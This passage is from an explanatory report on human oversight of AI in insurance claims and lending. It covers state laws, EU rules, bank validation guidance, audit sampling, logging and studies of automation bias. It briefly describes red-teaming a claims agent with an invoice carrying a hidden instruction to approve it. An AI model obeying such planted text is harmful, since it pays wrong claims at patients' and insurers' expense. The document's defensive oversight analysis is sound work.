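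At least 15 states now have laws on insurers' use of AI in coverage or payment decisions. RISE Health names 14: Alabama, Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. Manatt Health adds Minnesota. Counts vary because the lists define the subject differently. Indiana's law, for instance, concerns downcoding, in which an insurer changes a claim to a cheaper billing code. New York is on neither list, and its law doesn't mention AI. But the *State AI Health Tracker* points out that the law requires a clinical peer for every adverse determination, which rules out refusal by AI alone.

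Several of the newest statutes define the reviewer's task in more detail. Washington's, in force since June 2026, requires the reviewer to consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Insurers there must also report the percentage of their refusals that AI aided. Iowa's law, in force since July, allows AI to carry out the first review but not to be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request. Three more laws take effect in January 2027. Georgia's will require a clinical peer to take part in the review and prohibit AI from overriding that person's judgement. Utah's will require independent medical judgement, and Colorado's will require a qualified professional to review a medical-necessity refusal before the insurer issues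 it. Connecticut has gone beyond its statute with AI rules for state employees' health plans, which Golvala reported in September in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (2026).

### Why software may approve

These laws generally let insurers approve requests automatically. California's law is the least clear on this. One sentence allows only licensed professionals to make "a determination of medical necessity", which could include an approval. But that sentence refers back to a provision about refusals and modifications, and another provision lets ordinary staff approve requests.

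The main reason for the difference is that a wrong refusal harms the patient, not the insurer. That harm can justify sending nearly all proposed refusals to a person, as the threshold calculation showed. Insurers also have a financial reason to look for wrong approvals themselves and much less reason to look for wrong refusals. Their reported practice fits this pattern. The National Health Law Program cites a survey in which about three-quarters of health plans used AI for approvals and 8 to 12 percent used it to support refusals.

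Automatic approval can still influence refusals. If software approves 80 percent of requests, the clinician knows that it did not approve the ones she receives. She may start to treat this as evidence against the patient, even when the software has made no recommendation.

The laws also leave out many refusals. KFF notes that most apply to decisions about medical necessity and may not cover administrative decisions, such as whether a plan excludes a type of care. Texas explicitly allows automated systems for administrative support and fraud detection. Indiana and Illinois have extended human review to some payment decisions. Indiana bars insurers from downcoding a claim based solely on AI, without a professional's review of the medical record. From 2028, Illinois will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision.

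### ERISA and employer plans

State insurance laws do not reach most American workers with coverage through an employer. Many private employers self-insure, which means that they pay their workers' medical claims themselves and often hire an insurer only for the administration. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, generally exempts these plans from state insurance law, and KFF expects that it would also override state AI rules on claims review. If two workers carry cards from the same insurer but one employer has bought insurance and the other self-insures, state law may therefore guarantee a clinician's decision only to the first employer's worker.

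InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* reports that about 90 million people are in state-regulated plans and 156 million are in employer plans that state laws do not reach. The second figure probably overstates how many people those laws do not reach, because state rules still apply to insurance that employers buy for their workers.

Workers in self-insured plans have some federal protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, and the Affordable Care Act lets patients appeal certain refusals to an independent reviewer. But the Department of Labor has not explained what a full and fair review means when software is involved. It brought a case against a large claims administrator for refusing claims in bulk without judging the medical necessity of each, and the settlement created a fund to compensate patients. The allegations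 concerned automated processing, not necessarily AI.

*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Jennifer Oliva for states to regulate coverage algorithms as products, much as the federal government regulates medical devices, instead of regulating employers' plans. Vendors would have to validate an algorithm before selling it and monitor it afterwards, whoever used it. Courts have allowed states to apply general product-safety laws to things that ERISA plans buy, so such a law might survive a challenge under ERISA. Oliva concedes that courts could read ERISA more broadly. Even then, the law would cover Medicaid plans, state and local government plans and insurance that employers buy.

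### The dispute over federal pre-emption

The Trump administration wants a national AI policy to pre-empt, or override, state laws it considers burdensome. In 2025, Congress declined to pass a ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones by March 2026. Manatt Health reported in July that the Commerce Department had still not published its list.

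The order does not itself cancel any state law. In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard, says that the authority to pre-empt state law generally comes from Congress and that a challenge to the order would probably succeed. The National Health Law Program also argues that an executive order cannot pre-empt state law, but it warns that the threat of lawsuits may push states towards weaker rules.

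The Justice Department's first case concerned Colorado's general AI law, not its health insurance statute. In April 2026, the department supported a challenge by the AI company xAI, and a federal court paused enforcement. The legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May. As of late July, Manatt Health knew of no other action by the department under the order.

Bills in Congress could override some state AI laws. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave laws on the use of AI in force, probably including state rules on how insurers refuse care. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would pre-empt state AI laws and write the administration's AI agenda into law. The administration has recommended keeping general state laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. According to KFF, it is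 unclear which health insurance protections a federal law would leave in place.

### Credit and insurance in the EU

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan is a standard example. Solely automated decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data, including those made by health insurers.

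The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm every result as a token gesture. They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored the probability that a woman would repay a loan, and a bank refused her credit after receiving the score. She asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision, but the German court handling the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal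 had counted as a decision, the woman could not have obtained the explanation from either company, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The system in that case was a predictive model, but the reasoning could also apply to an agent that recommends refusals to an employee who nearly always follows them. Under this test, how strongly the outcome depends on the recommendation matters more than who formally makes the decision.

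The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes fraud detection, and the insurance category does not mention claims handling. A bank's fraud-alert agent or a private insurer's claims agent may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it can freeze a payment or refuse a claim.

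Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its logs. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the insurance uses listed in the Act.

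### Reasons for refusing a loan in the US

US lending law does not generally require a person to decide. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards.

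This duty applies even if no employee saw the application. An inspector can compare the stated reasons with the factors that determined the model's result. The applicant can also find some errors herself. If the letter says she missed a payment that she made on time, she can dispute it, whereas a bank employee might have had no reason to doubt the record. She is less able to help if the stated reason is true but the model gives it too much weight.

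### What an inspector could check

The verbs in these laws determine what evidence an organisation needs to show that it complied.

| Law | What it requires | What records could show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A professional must review an expected refusal | Her licence, and that she reviewed it before the insurer issued it | What she read and whether she considered disagreeing |
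| Medicaid managed care, Illinois | A qualified person must make the refusal | Who decided and with what expertise | How much of the decision came from software |
| Washington | The reviewer must consider three kinds of information | Whether she opened each document | How carefully she read them |
| Arizona, Utah | The reviewer must use independent medical judgement | How often she departs from recommendations | Whether she agrees because the software is right |
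| Texas | Software may not make a refusal, even partly | What the system produced and what happened next | Whether a recommendation counts |
| GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision may not be solely automated, with exceptions | How closely outcomes follow scores | How close is too close |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | People must be able to override the system and have the competence to oversee it | Training records and a working override | Whether they notice errors |

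Under Arizona's rule, a medical director must individually review a refusal and may not rely "solely on recommendations from any other source", according to a summary by the American Medical Association (AMA). This duty is more demanding than review alone, but an inspector cannot directly observe whether the director judged independently.

None of the laws in the table appears to set a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or a minimum detection rate. The California, Illinois and Texas provisions and the cited GDPR and AI Act articles contain no such requirement, and summaries of the other state laws mention none. The time limits in these laws are maximums. California, for instance, gives an insurer five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. These limits protect patients from long waits, but an understaffed insurer can meet them by spending less time on each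 file. The AI Act's one numerical requirement for human review, that two people verify certain biometric identifications, does not apply to credit or insurance.

Some laws do require checks of the software. The California Department of Insurance's guidance on SB 1120, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), tells insurers to review their tools' performance, use and outcomes periodically. It doesn't set a required level of accuracy or a test for the people who review the tools' output. The insurance regulators' model bulletin and the model risk guidance for banks likewise concern an organisation's controls more than individual reviews.

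Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made a similar criticism, telling KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen required a person to sign off on the AI's decision without specifying what that involves. He also expected automation bias to grow over time.

### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some prohibited solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green argued from earlier experiments and field studies that people generally cannot do what these policies expect, because they often misjudge an algorithm's advice, following it when it is bad and overriding it when it is good.

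Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight can do harm. The promise of a human check helps an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Green would instead require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review and reject the plan.

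The argument is about government, and mostly about predictive algorithms. How far it applies to insurance depends partly on what insurers would do without the human-review rule. If they would give up automated refusals, the rule helps to legitimise those refusals. If they would let software refuse by itself, even a weak rule adds a cost to each refusal and identifies someone who can answer the doctor's call. California's requirement to name the responsible professional therefore has some value even if that person misses many errors, although it also makes them easy to blame.

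In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers should specify what the person overseeing a machine is there to do, such as correct errors, explain decisions or take responsibility, and should regulate the person and machine as one system. For example, a clinician who checks for errors needs time and access to the file, while one who explains a refusal to the patient needs to understand the reasons for it.

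Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a related criticism of the AI Act in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They point out that Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, although the causes of this bias include the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. They propose that the Act's technical standards draw on current research into how people work with AI, and that both providers and the organisations using the systems be accountable. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker propose measuring oversight with signal detection theory, which assesses how well a reviewer can distinguish wrong outputs from right ones separately from how readily the reviewer objects. For example, a reviewer who rejects every output catches every error without showing any ability to recognise errors.

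A testable law could require insurers to mix cases with known errors into reviewers' normal work and report both how many errors they correct and how many sound decisions they reverse. This would be harder to satisfy without careful review than a minimum review time, which a reviewer can meet by leaving a file open. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as real ones, and someone other than the insurer should choose them. A sample of 100 planted errors would be enough to distinguish reviewers who detect 70 percent of errors from a team that accepts almost everything, because the reviewers' measured rate would usually fall between 61 and 79 percent.

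## Who validates the agent and who answers for it

A test with planted errors proves little if the manager who benefits from the agent's savings also chooses the errors and marks the results. Banks and insurers therefore separate the people who run an automated process from the people who check it, usually under an arrangement called the three lines of defence.

### Three lines of defence

The first line is the business unit that runs the process. For a claims agent, this includes the case reviewers, the supervisor who sets their caseloads, and the business owner, usually a senior claims manager, who decides what the agent is for and answers for its results. The second line is risk and compliance staff who do not report to the business owner. It includes an independent validator, who tests whether the agent works, and a compliance officer, who checks that its use is lawful. The third line,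 internal audit, checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

The outside vendor belongs to none of these lines, although it may know more about the agent than anyone at the insurer. An employee on shift should also have the authority to stop the agent, because a committee that meets monthly cannot act in time to halt a payment run.

Case reviewers are part of the process, so their approvals do not count as independent validation. The validator has to test the agent and the reviewers together. A reviewer should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this," according to the State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation*, a form for public employees who use AI. That standard is reasonable for someone who had time to check a document before releasing it. A claims reviewer with 4.8 minutes per file can answer for her own decisions, but the business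 owner has to answer for the caseload, the escalation rule and the claims the reviewer never saw.

### How agents strain the arrangement

The three lines work best when a system stays the same between tests. An insurer that rents a language model may validate one version in March and run another in April without changing anything itself. Even a more accurate model can cause trouble if it escalates fewer claims.

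A claims manager at the insurer can also change the agent by rewriting its instructions in an afternoon, and the edit may look as minor as a change to an office memo. Risk staff who approve every such edit become part of the operation they are supposed to assess, but if they approve none, the business unit decides for itself which changes need a test.

Periodic audits may come too late. At 80 errors a day among auto-cleared claims, a quarterly audit would come after about 4,800 wrong decisions. A risk team might use a second agent to keep up, but if both agents use the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes, even if different departments run them.

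### US bank guidance

From 2011 until April 2026, the main US reference on validation was SR 11-7, guidance from bank regulators. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal regulators, replaced it. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. A validator lacks that standing if the business owner can simply overrule them.

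The guidance divides validation into three parts. Validators assess whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense, compare its outputs with what happened, and monitor whether it still works as conditions change. Banks generally do the initial validation before they use a model. If they urgently need the model sooner, they can limit its use or watch it more closely. Internal audit evaluates this work without repeating it.

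A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but adds that a bank's general risk practices should guide its controls for them. The guidance also excludes deterministic rules. In the suspicious-payment example, it would therefore cover the statistical score that triggers an alert, but not the fixed rules or the agent that closes the alert. The guidance is not binding, and ignoring it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announces the agencies' plans to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

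In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that does cover agents. Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called AI. The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

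The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists steps a bank may take, such as naming accountable owners, reassessing an agent after material changes and testing how to suspend it. The firm notes that the framework creates no requirements for banks. An examiner can ask how a national bank validated its payments agent, but neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires the bank to run any particular test.

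State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. Broker-dealers have separate supervision rules.

### Singapore, Thailand and US insurance regulators

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes agents. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls, which matter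 most for validation, take effect a year later. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

The guidelines make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions also remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. A bank in Singapore therefore cannot answer a customer's complaint by blaming its vendor. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules also bind the organisation using the system. Breaches carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026).

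MAS and industry partners have also proposed technical checkpoints that verify and record each action an agent proposes before it runs, to keep the agent within its mandate and risk limits (Xinhua, *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance*, 2026). A checkpoint could block a $50,000 payment by an agent with a $5,000 limit, but it might not catch a $500 payment for the wrong treatment. MAS is also developing a protocol to help institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, 2026).

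The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy is more specific about which decisions need a person. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, reports that the policy requires human participation or oversight whenever AI is used for strategic functions, including approving credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals and transfers. As described, the duty depends on the function, not the technology, so it would cover an agent that approves transfers. But "participation or oversight" could mean that a person approves each transfer or supervises an agent that approves thousands.

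In the US, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, which state regulators can issue as their own. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it, according to KFF. The bulletin covers all state-regulated insurance and activities from pricing to claims payment and fraud detection. Regulators can ask about any AI system or predictive model that an insurer or its vendor uses, and request information on validation, testing and audits. That wording is broad enough to include AI agents, although KFF describes no provisions specific to them, such as limits on the actions they may take.

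### Testing before release

Suppose the insurer with 10,000 claims a day is about to introduce its agent. The validator first tests it on past claims whose correct outcomes are known. Two experienced reviewers independently decide each claim without seeing the agent's answer, and a third settles their disagreements. With a random sample of 1,000 claims, the validator can measure a 2 percent error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. Rare but serious mistakes may not appear in that sample, so the validator adds difficult claims and scores them separately. The vendor should not see any of these claims in advance, because it could tune the agent to them.

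The validator also has to check what the agent does, because the agent could write a correct explanation and still pay the wrong provider. The validator should run some claims several times, since the agent may handle the same claim differently each time. Shankar S's response to a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists the report's suggested controls for agents. They include monitoring intermediate steps and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the agent misbehave. For example, a tester might submit an invoice containing a hidden instruction to approve it.

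Next, the agent processes live claims beside human staff, but its decisions have no effect. Suppose each claim needs a yes-or-no decision, the agent gets 2 percent wrong and staff 3 percent, and their errors are unrelated. The agent and staff will disagree on about 490 of 10,000 claims. Treating every disagreement as the agent's error would make it look more than twice as error-prone as it is, so someone has to work out who was right. They will also agree on about six wrong decisions, or more if both misread an ambiguous coverage rule in the same way.

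A parallel run does not test how reviewers behave once they see the agent's recommendations. The insurer can begin to learn this from a limited release, in which the agent's decisions take effect for a small group of claims, such as routine bills under $500 in one state. A daily cap limits losses, staff check more claims than they will later, and the validator plants errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.

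The insurer should decide in advance what results would justify expanding the release. Kang proposes such a test for agents that write software in regulated industries, under which oversight can be relaxed after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5 percent and approval from compliance staff. Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence, because if one deployment in ten were faulty, a run of 20 clean ones would still occur about 12 percent of the time.

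### Auditing auto-cleared claims

After full release, the agent clears 9,000 claims a day without review, and 80 of those decisions are wrong. The insurer does not know the number of errors. To estimate it, the validator selects a random sample of these claims and has someone decide them again without seeing the agent's decisions.

With 80 errors among 9,000 daily claims, a sample of 300 contains between two and three errors on average. The chance that it contains none is about (1 − 80/9,000)^300, or 7 percent, so roughly one daily audit in 15 would find nothing wrong. Finding no errors supports only an upper bound of about 1 percent on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence, because a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time at that rate. That bound would allow up to 90 errors a day, more than the agent makes. Reducing it to 0.1 percent would take a sample of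 about 3,000 error-free claims.

Finding a few errors also leaves the true rate uncertain. Three errors in 300 claims are compatible with a rate of about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or roughly 20 to 260 errors a day. After ten days, the validator would have audited 3,000 claims and found about 27 errors, which would narrow the range to 0.6–1.3 percent. At 4.8 minutes a claim, the audit takes 24 hours of work each day, so the insurer would need three more reviewers. At the $20 per review assumed earlier, the audit would cost $6,000 a day.

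These figures assume that auditors make no mistakes. If auditors are only as accurate as the case reviewers, they miss 30 percent of errors, and the chance of finding none rises to about 15 percent. They also object to 2 percent of sound decisions, which produces about six false findings a day alongside two real ones. The insurer would then estimate the agent's error rate at about three times its true value. A second person therefore has to check each finding, and auditors need more time per claim than reviewers get.

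Random audits are expensive, but they don't rely on the agent to identify its own doubtful cases. Shankar S criticises the Financial Stability Board report for examples in which a person intervenes when the AI's output has low confidence. In such arrangements, the AI system determines when a person oversees it.

### Drift and retesting

An agent can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, which engineers call drift. New billing codes may come into use, or providers may learn which phrases get claims approved. The validator can watch for drift by tracking the share of claims escalated, the average payment, the share of decisions reversed on appeal and the audit results. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework recommends monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

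Even if the agent's accuracy stays the same, a daily audit of 300 claims will find five or more errors on about one day in eight by chance. An insurer that investigated every such day would waste much of its effort. But if the error rate doubled, the ten-day total would rise from about 27 to about 53, an increase very unlikely to happen by chance.

Other changes are sudden, such as a new model, revised instructions, access to another tool or a different coverage policy. Before any of these goes live, the validator should repeat the tests with known answers. It also helps to run the old and new versions on the same recent claims, so that people need to examine only those on which the versions differ. Reviewers should be tested again with planted errors when their caseloads change, even if the agent stays the same.

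Vendors can make all of this harder. The Federal Reserve's guidance acknowledges that they may withhold code, data or methods, but still recommends that banks learn how a vendor's model works and monitor its results. An insurer can test an agent's outputs without seeing its code. The insurer also needs a contract that obliges the vendor to announce changes and keep the tested version available. If the vendor will not agree, the insurer can run a small set of known claims through the agent every morning to detect unannounced changes.

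### What a log has to show

The OCC framework includes a note that AI helped prepare it and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Readers cannot tell from this note what the person checked or changed. A claims system that records only a name and an approval has the same weakness.

Approval counts do not solve the problem, because reviewers who mostly correct errors can have the same approval rate as reviewers who overrule the agent at random. In the example, reviewers correct 84 errors among 1,000 escalated claims and wrongly reverse 18 sound decisions, so they approve the agent's decisions on the other 898. Reviewers who overruled 102 decisions at random would also approve 898, but they would correct only about 12 errors and introduce about 90.

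To show that a review was real, the log should allow an outsider to reconstruct the case as the reviewer saw it. For each case, it should record:

- the versions of the model, instructions and coverage criteria that the agent used
- the agent's steps, its proposed decision and the reason for escalation
- the documents available to the reviewer, and which of them she opened and when
- her identity and qualifications, and how many cases were waiting
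- her decision, her reasons and anything she changed
- whether the action was still on hold when she decided, and what the system did next.

Several of these items, including timestamps, reasons and a record of changes, are also in Kang's list of evidence for high-risk software. Kang recommends storage that allows new entries but no edits to old ones, so that nobody can change the record later to make it look better.

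Organisations often overlook whether an action was still on hold when someone overrode it. A contributor to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, argues that most current tools can show that a person overrode a system but not that the action was still reversible at the time. If an analyst rejects a transfer at 10:02 but the money left at 10:01, the log records an override that had no effect. The system has to record the payment's status at the moment of decision, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

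Even a complete log does not show whether the reviewer thought about the case. The insurer can learn more by hiding the agent's recommendation in a random sample of cases until the reviewer records her own decision. If she agrees with the agent 85 percent of the time when its recommendation is hidden and 99 percent when it is visible, the recommendation is influencing her. The insurer can then plant errors to test whether that influence makes her decisions better or worse.

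### One claims agent

Suppose the insurer allows its agent to approve and pay claims but not to refuse them. It could divide the responsibilities as follows.

| Role | Holder | Decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Head of claims | What the agent may pay and how many reviewers it needs | Cannot release it without the validator's agreement |
| Case reviewer | One of ten physicians | Each escalated claim she receives | Does not answer for claims she never saw |
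| Reviewers' supervisor | Medical director | Caseloads and training | Does not choose the planted errors |
| Independent validator | Head of model testing in the risk department | Whether test results justify release | Does not build or run the agent |
| Compliance officer | Senior lawyer in the compliance department | Whether the arrangement meets the law on refusals | Does not decide individual claims |
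| Internal auditor | Member of the audit team | Whether the validator and compliance officer did their work | Does not design the tests |
| Vendor | AI company | Which updates to offer | Cannot install them without the insurer's consent |
| Person who can stop the agent | Duty manager on each shift | When to suspend automatic payments | Cannot restart them alone |

One night, the vendor mistakenly moves the agent to a new model. The next day, the agent escalates 600 claims instead of 1,000. The reviewers have no reason to complain, since they have more time for each claim, and the head of claims may see the change as an improvement. But the validator has set an alarm to go off if the number of escalations changes by more than a quarter. The alarm goes to the duty manager, who suspends payments.

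The ten physicians can review 1,000 claims a day, so if they had to decide every claim, each day with the agent stopped would leave them with nine more days of work. A duty manager who knows this may hesitate to stop the agent. The insurer therefore needs a tested fallback, which here is the previous version of the agent. The validator uses the known claims to confirm that the old version is working as before, and the duty manager and the head of claims agree to restart payments.

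The validator then runs the old version on the claims the new one cleared, and finds 400 that the old version would have escalated. If they resemble the usual escalated claims, about 48 decisions are wrong. Physicians review all 400, and the insurer corrects the payments. The head of claims answers to patients, providers and the regulator for the errors, while the vendor answers to the insurer under the contract. The internal auditor later examines how an update reached the live system without the insurer's consent.

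## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

The invented insurer's reviewers were assumed to correct 70 percent of the errors they saw. Experiments can measure the detection rate because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Researchers typically give people cases with AI recommendations, some deliberately wrong, and compare their results with those of people who had better advice or none. Most of these experiments concern single recommendations from predictive models or chatbots, but a few tested people who reviewed an agent's work.

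### Results up to 2024

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This pattern supports the aim of learning to defer, which is to send people only the cases they judge better than the software does.

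A well-known trial from the same year fits this pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although the model did well by itself. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later GPT-4 trial found a modest improvement, and other recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors are also trained in AI.

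These averages combine the help people get from good advice with the harm they suffer from bad advice. In several newer experiments, researchers planted errors in the advice to measure the harm separately.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists catch wrong AI suggestions about mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. The radiologists might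 have misjudged some of those 12 mammograms without any suggestion, so the wrong suggestions may not have caused the whole drop.

Advice from language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a model's recommendations if they wished. One group received correct recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored about 14 percentage points lower, even though all the doctors had received AI training.

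*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong outputs. They may also have the most to gain from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that improvement, and having the model reason further did not restore it.

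A trial in cardiology had a better result. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of the responses from AMIE, Google's medical AI system. Cardiologists working with AMIE identified most of the fabrications, made fewer errors overall and produced assessments that evaluators preferred. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5 percent includes only fabrications the cardiologists noticed, so it can't be used to calculate how many errors they missed.

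### Lenders and recruiters

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the largest experiment of this kind with working professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 bank and human-resources staff in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose productive workers or reliable borrowers.

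One group decided without AI. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" predictive model that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned the third group that relying on theirs could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each applicant's gender had affected the grade.

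Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model they showed no gender preference, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

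Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, so blind obedience does not explain these results. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model. A reviewer who often disagrees with a model can still pass on its bias, so a high override rate is weak evidence of good oversight.

Reviewers may also accept advice selectively when it fits a stereotype. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) describes how Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this with decisions about people from different ethnic groups. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias, but participants relied more on negative advice when it concerned a negatively stereotyped minority. A claims reviewer who believes that patients with back pain exaggerate might likewise accept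 the software's refusals of their claims too easily, while checking other refusals carefully.

In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, 260 people selected job applicants using scores from a hiring algorithm. One group received biased scores. When asked, about 60 percent of that group did not report noticing the bias, and people with more negative attitudes towards the applicants it disadvantaged were more likely to miss it. Even so, this group changed more of the algorithm's scores than the group with unbiased scores. Some participants evidently corrected individual scores that looked wrong without recognising the pattern.

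The Joint Research Centre's data give less support to the idea of selective acceptance, because participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no AI.

### Officer cadets and aircraft

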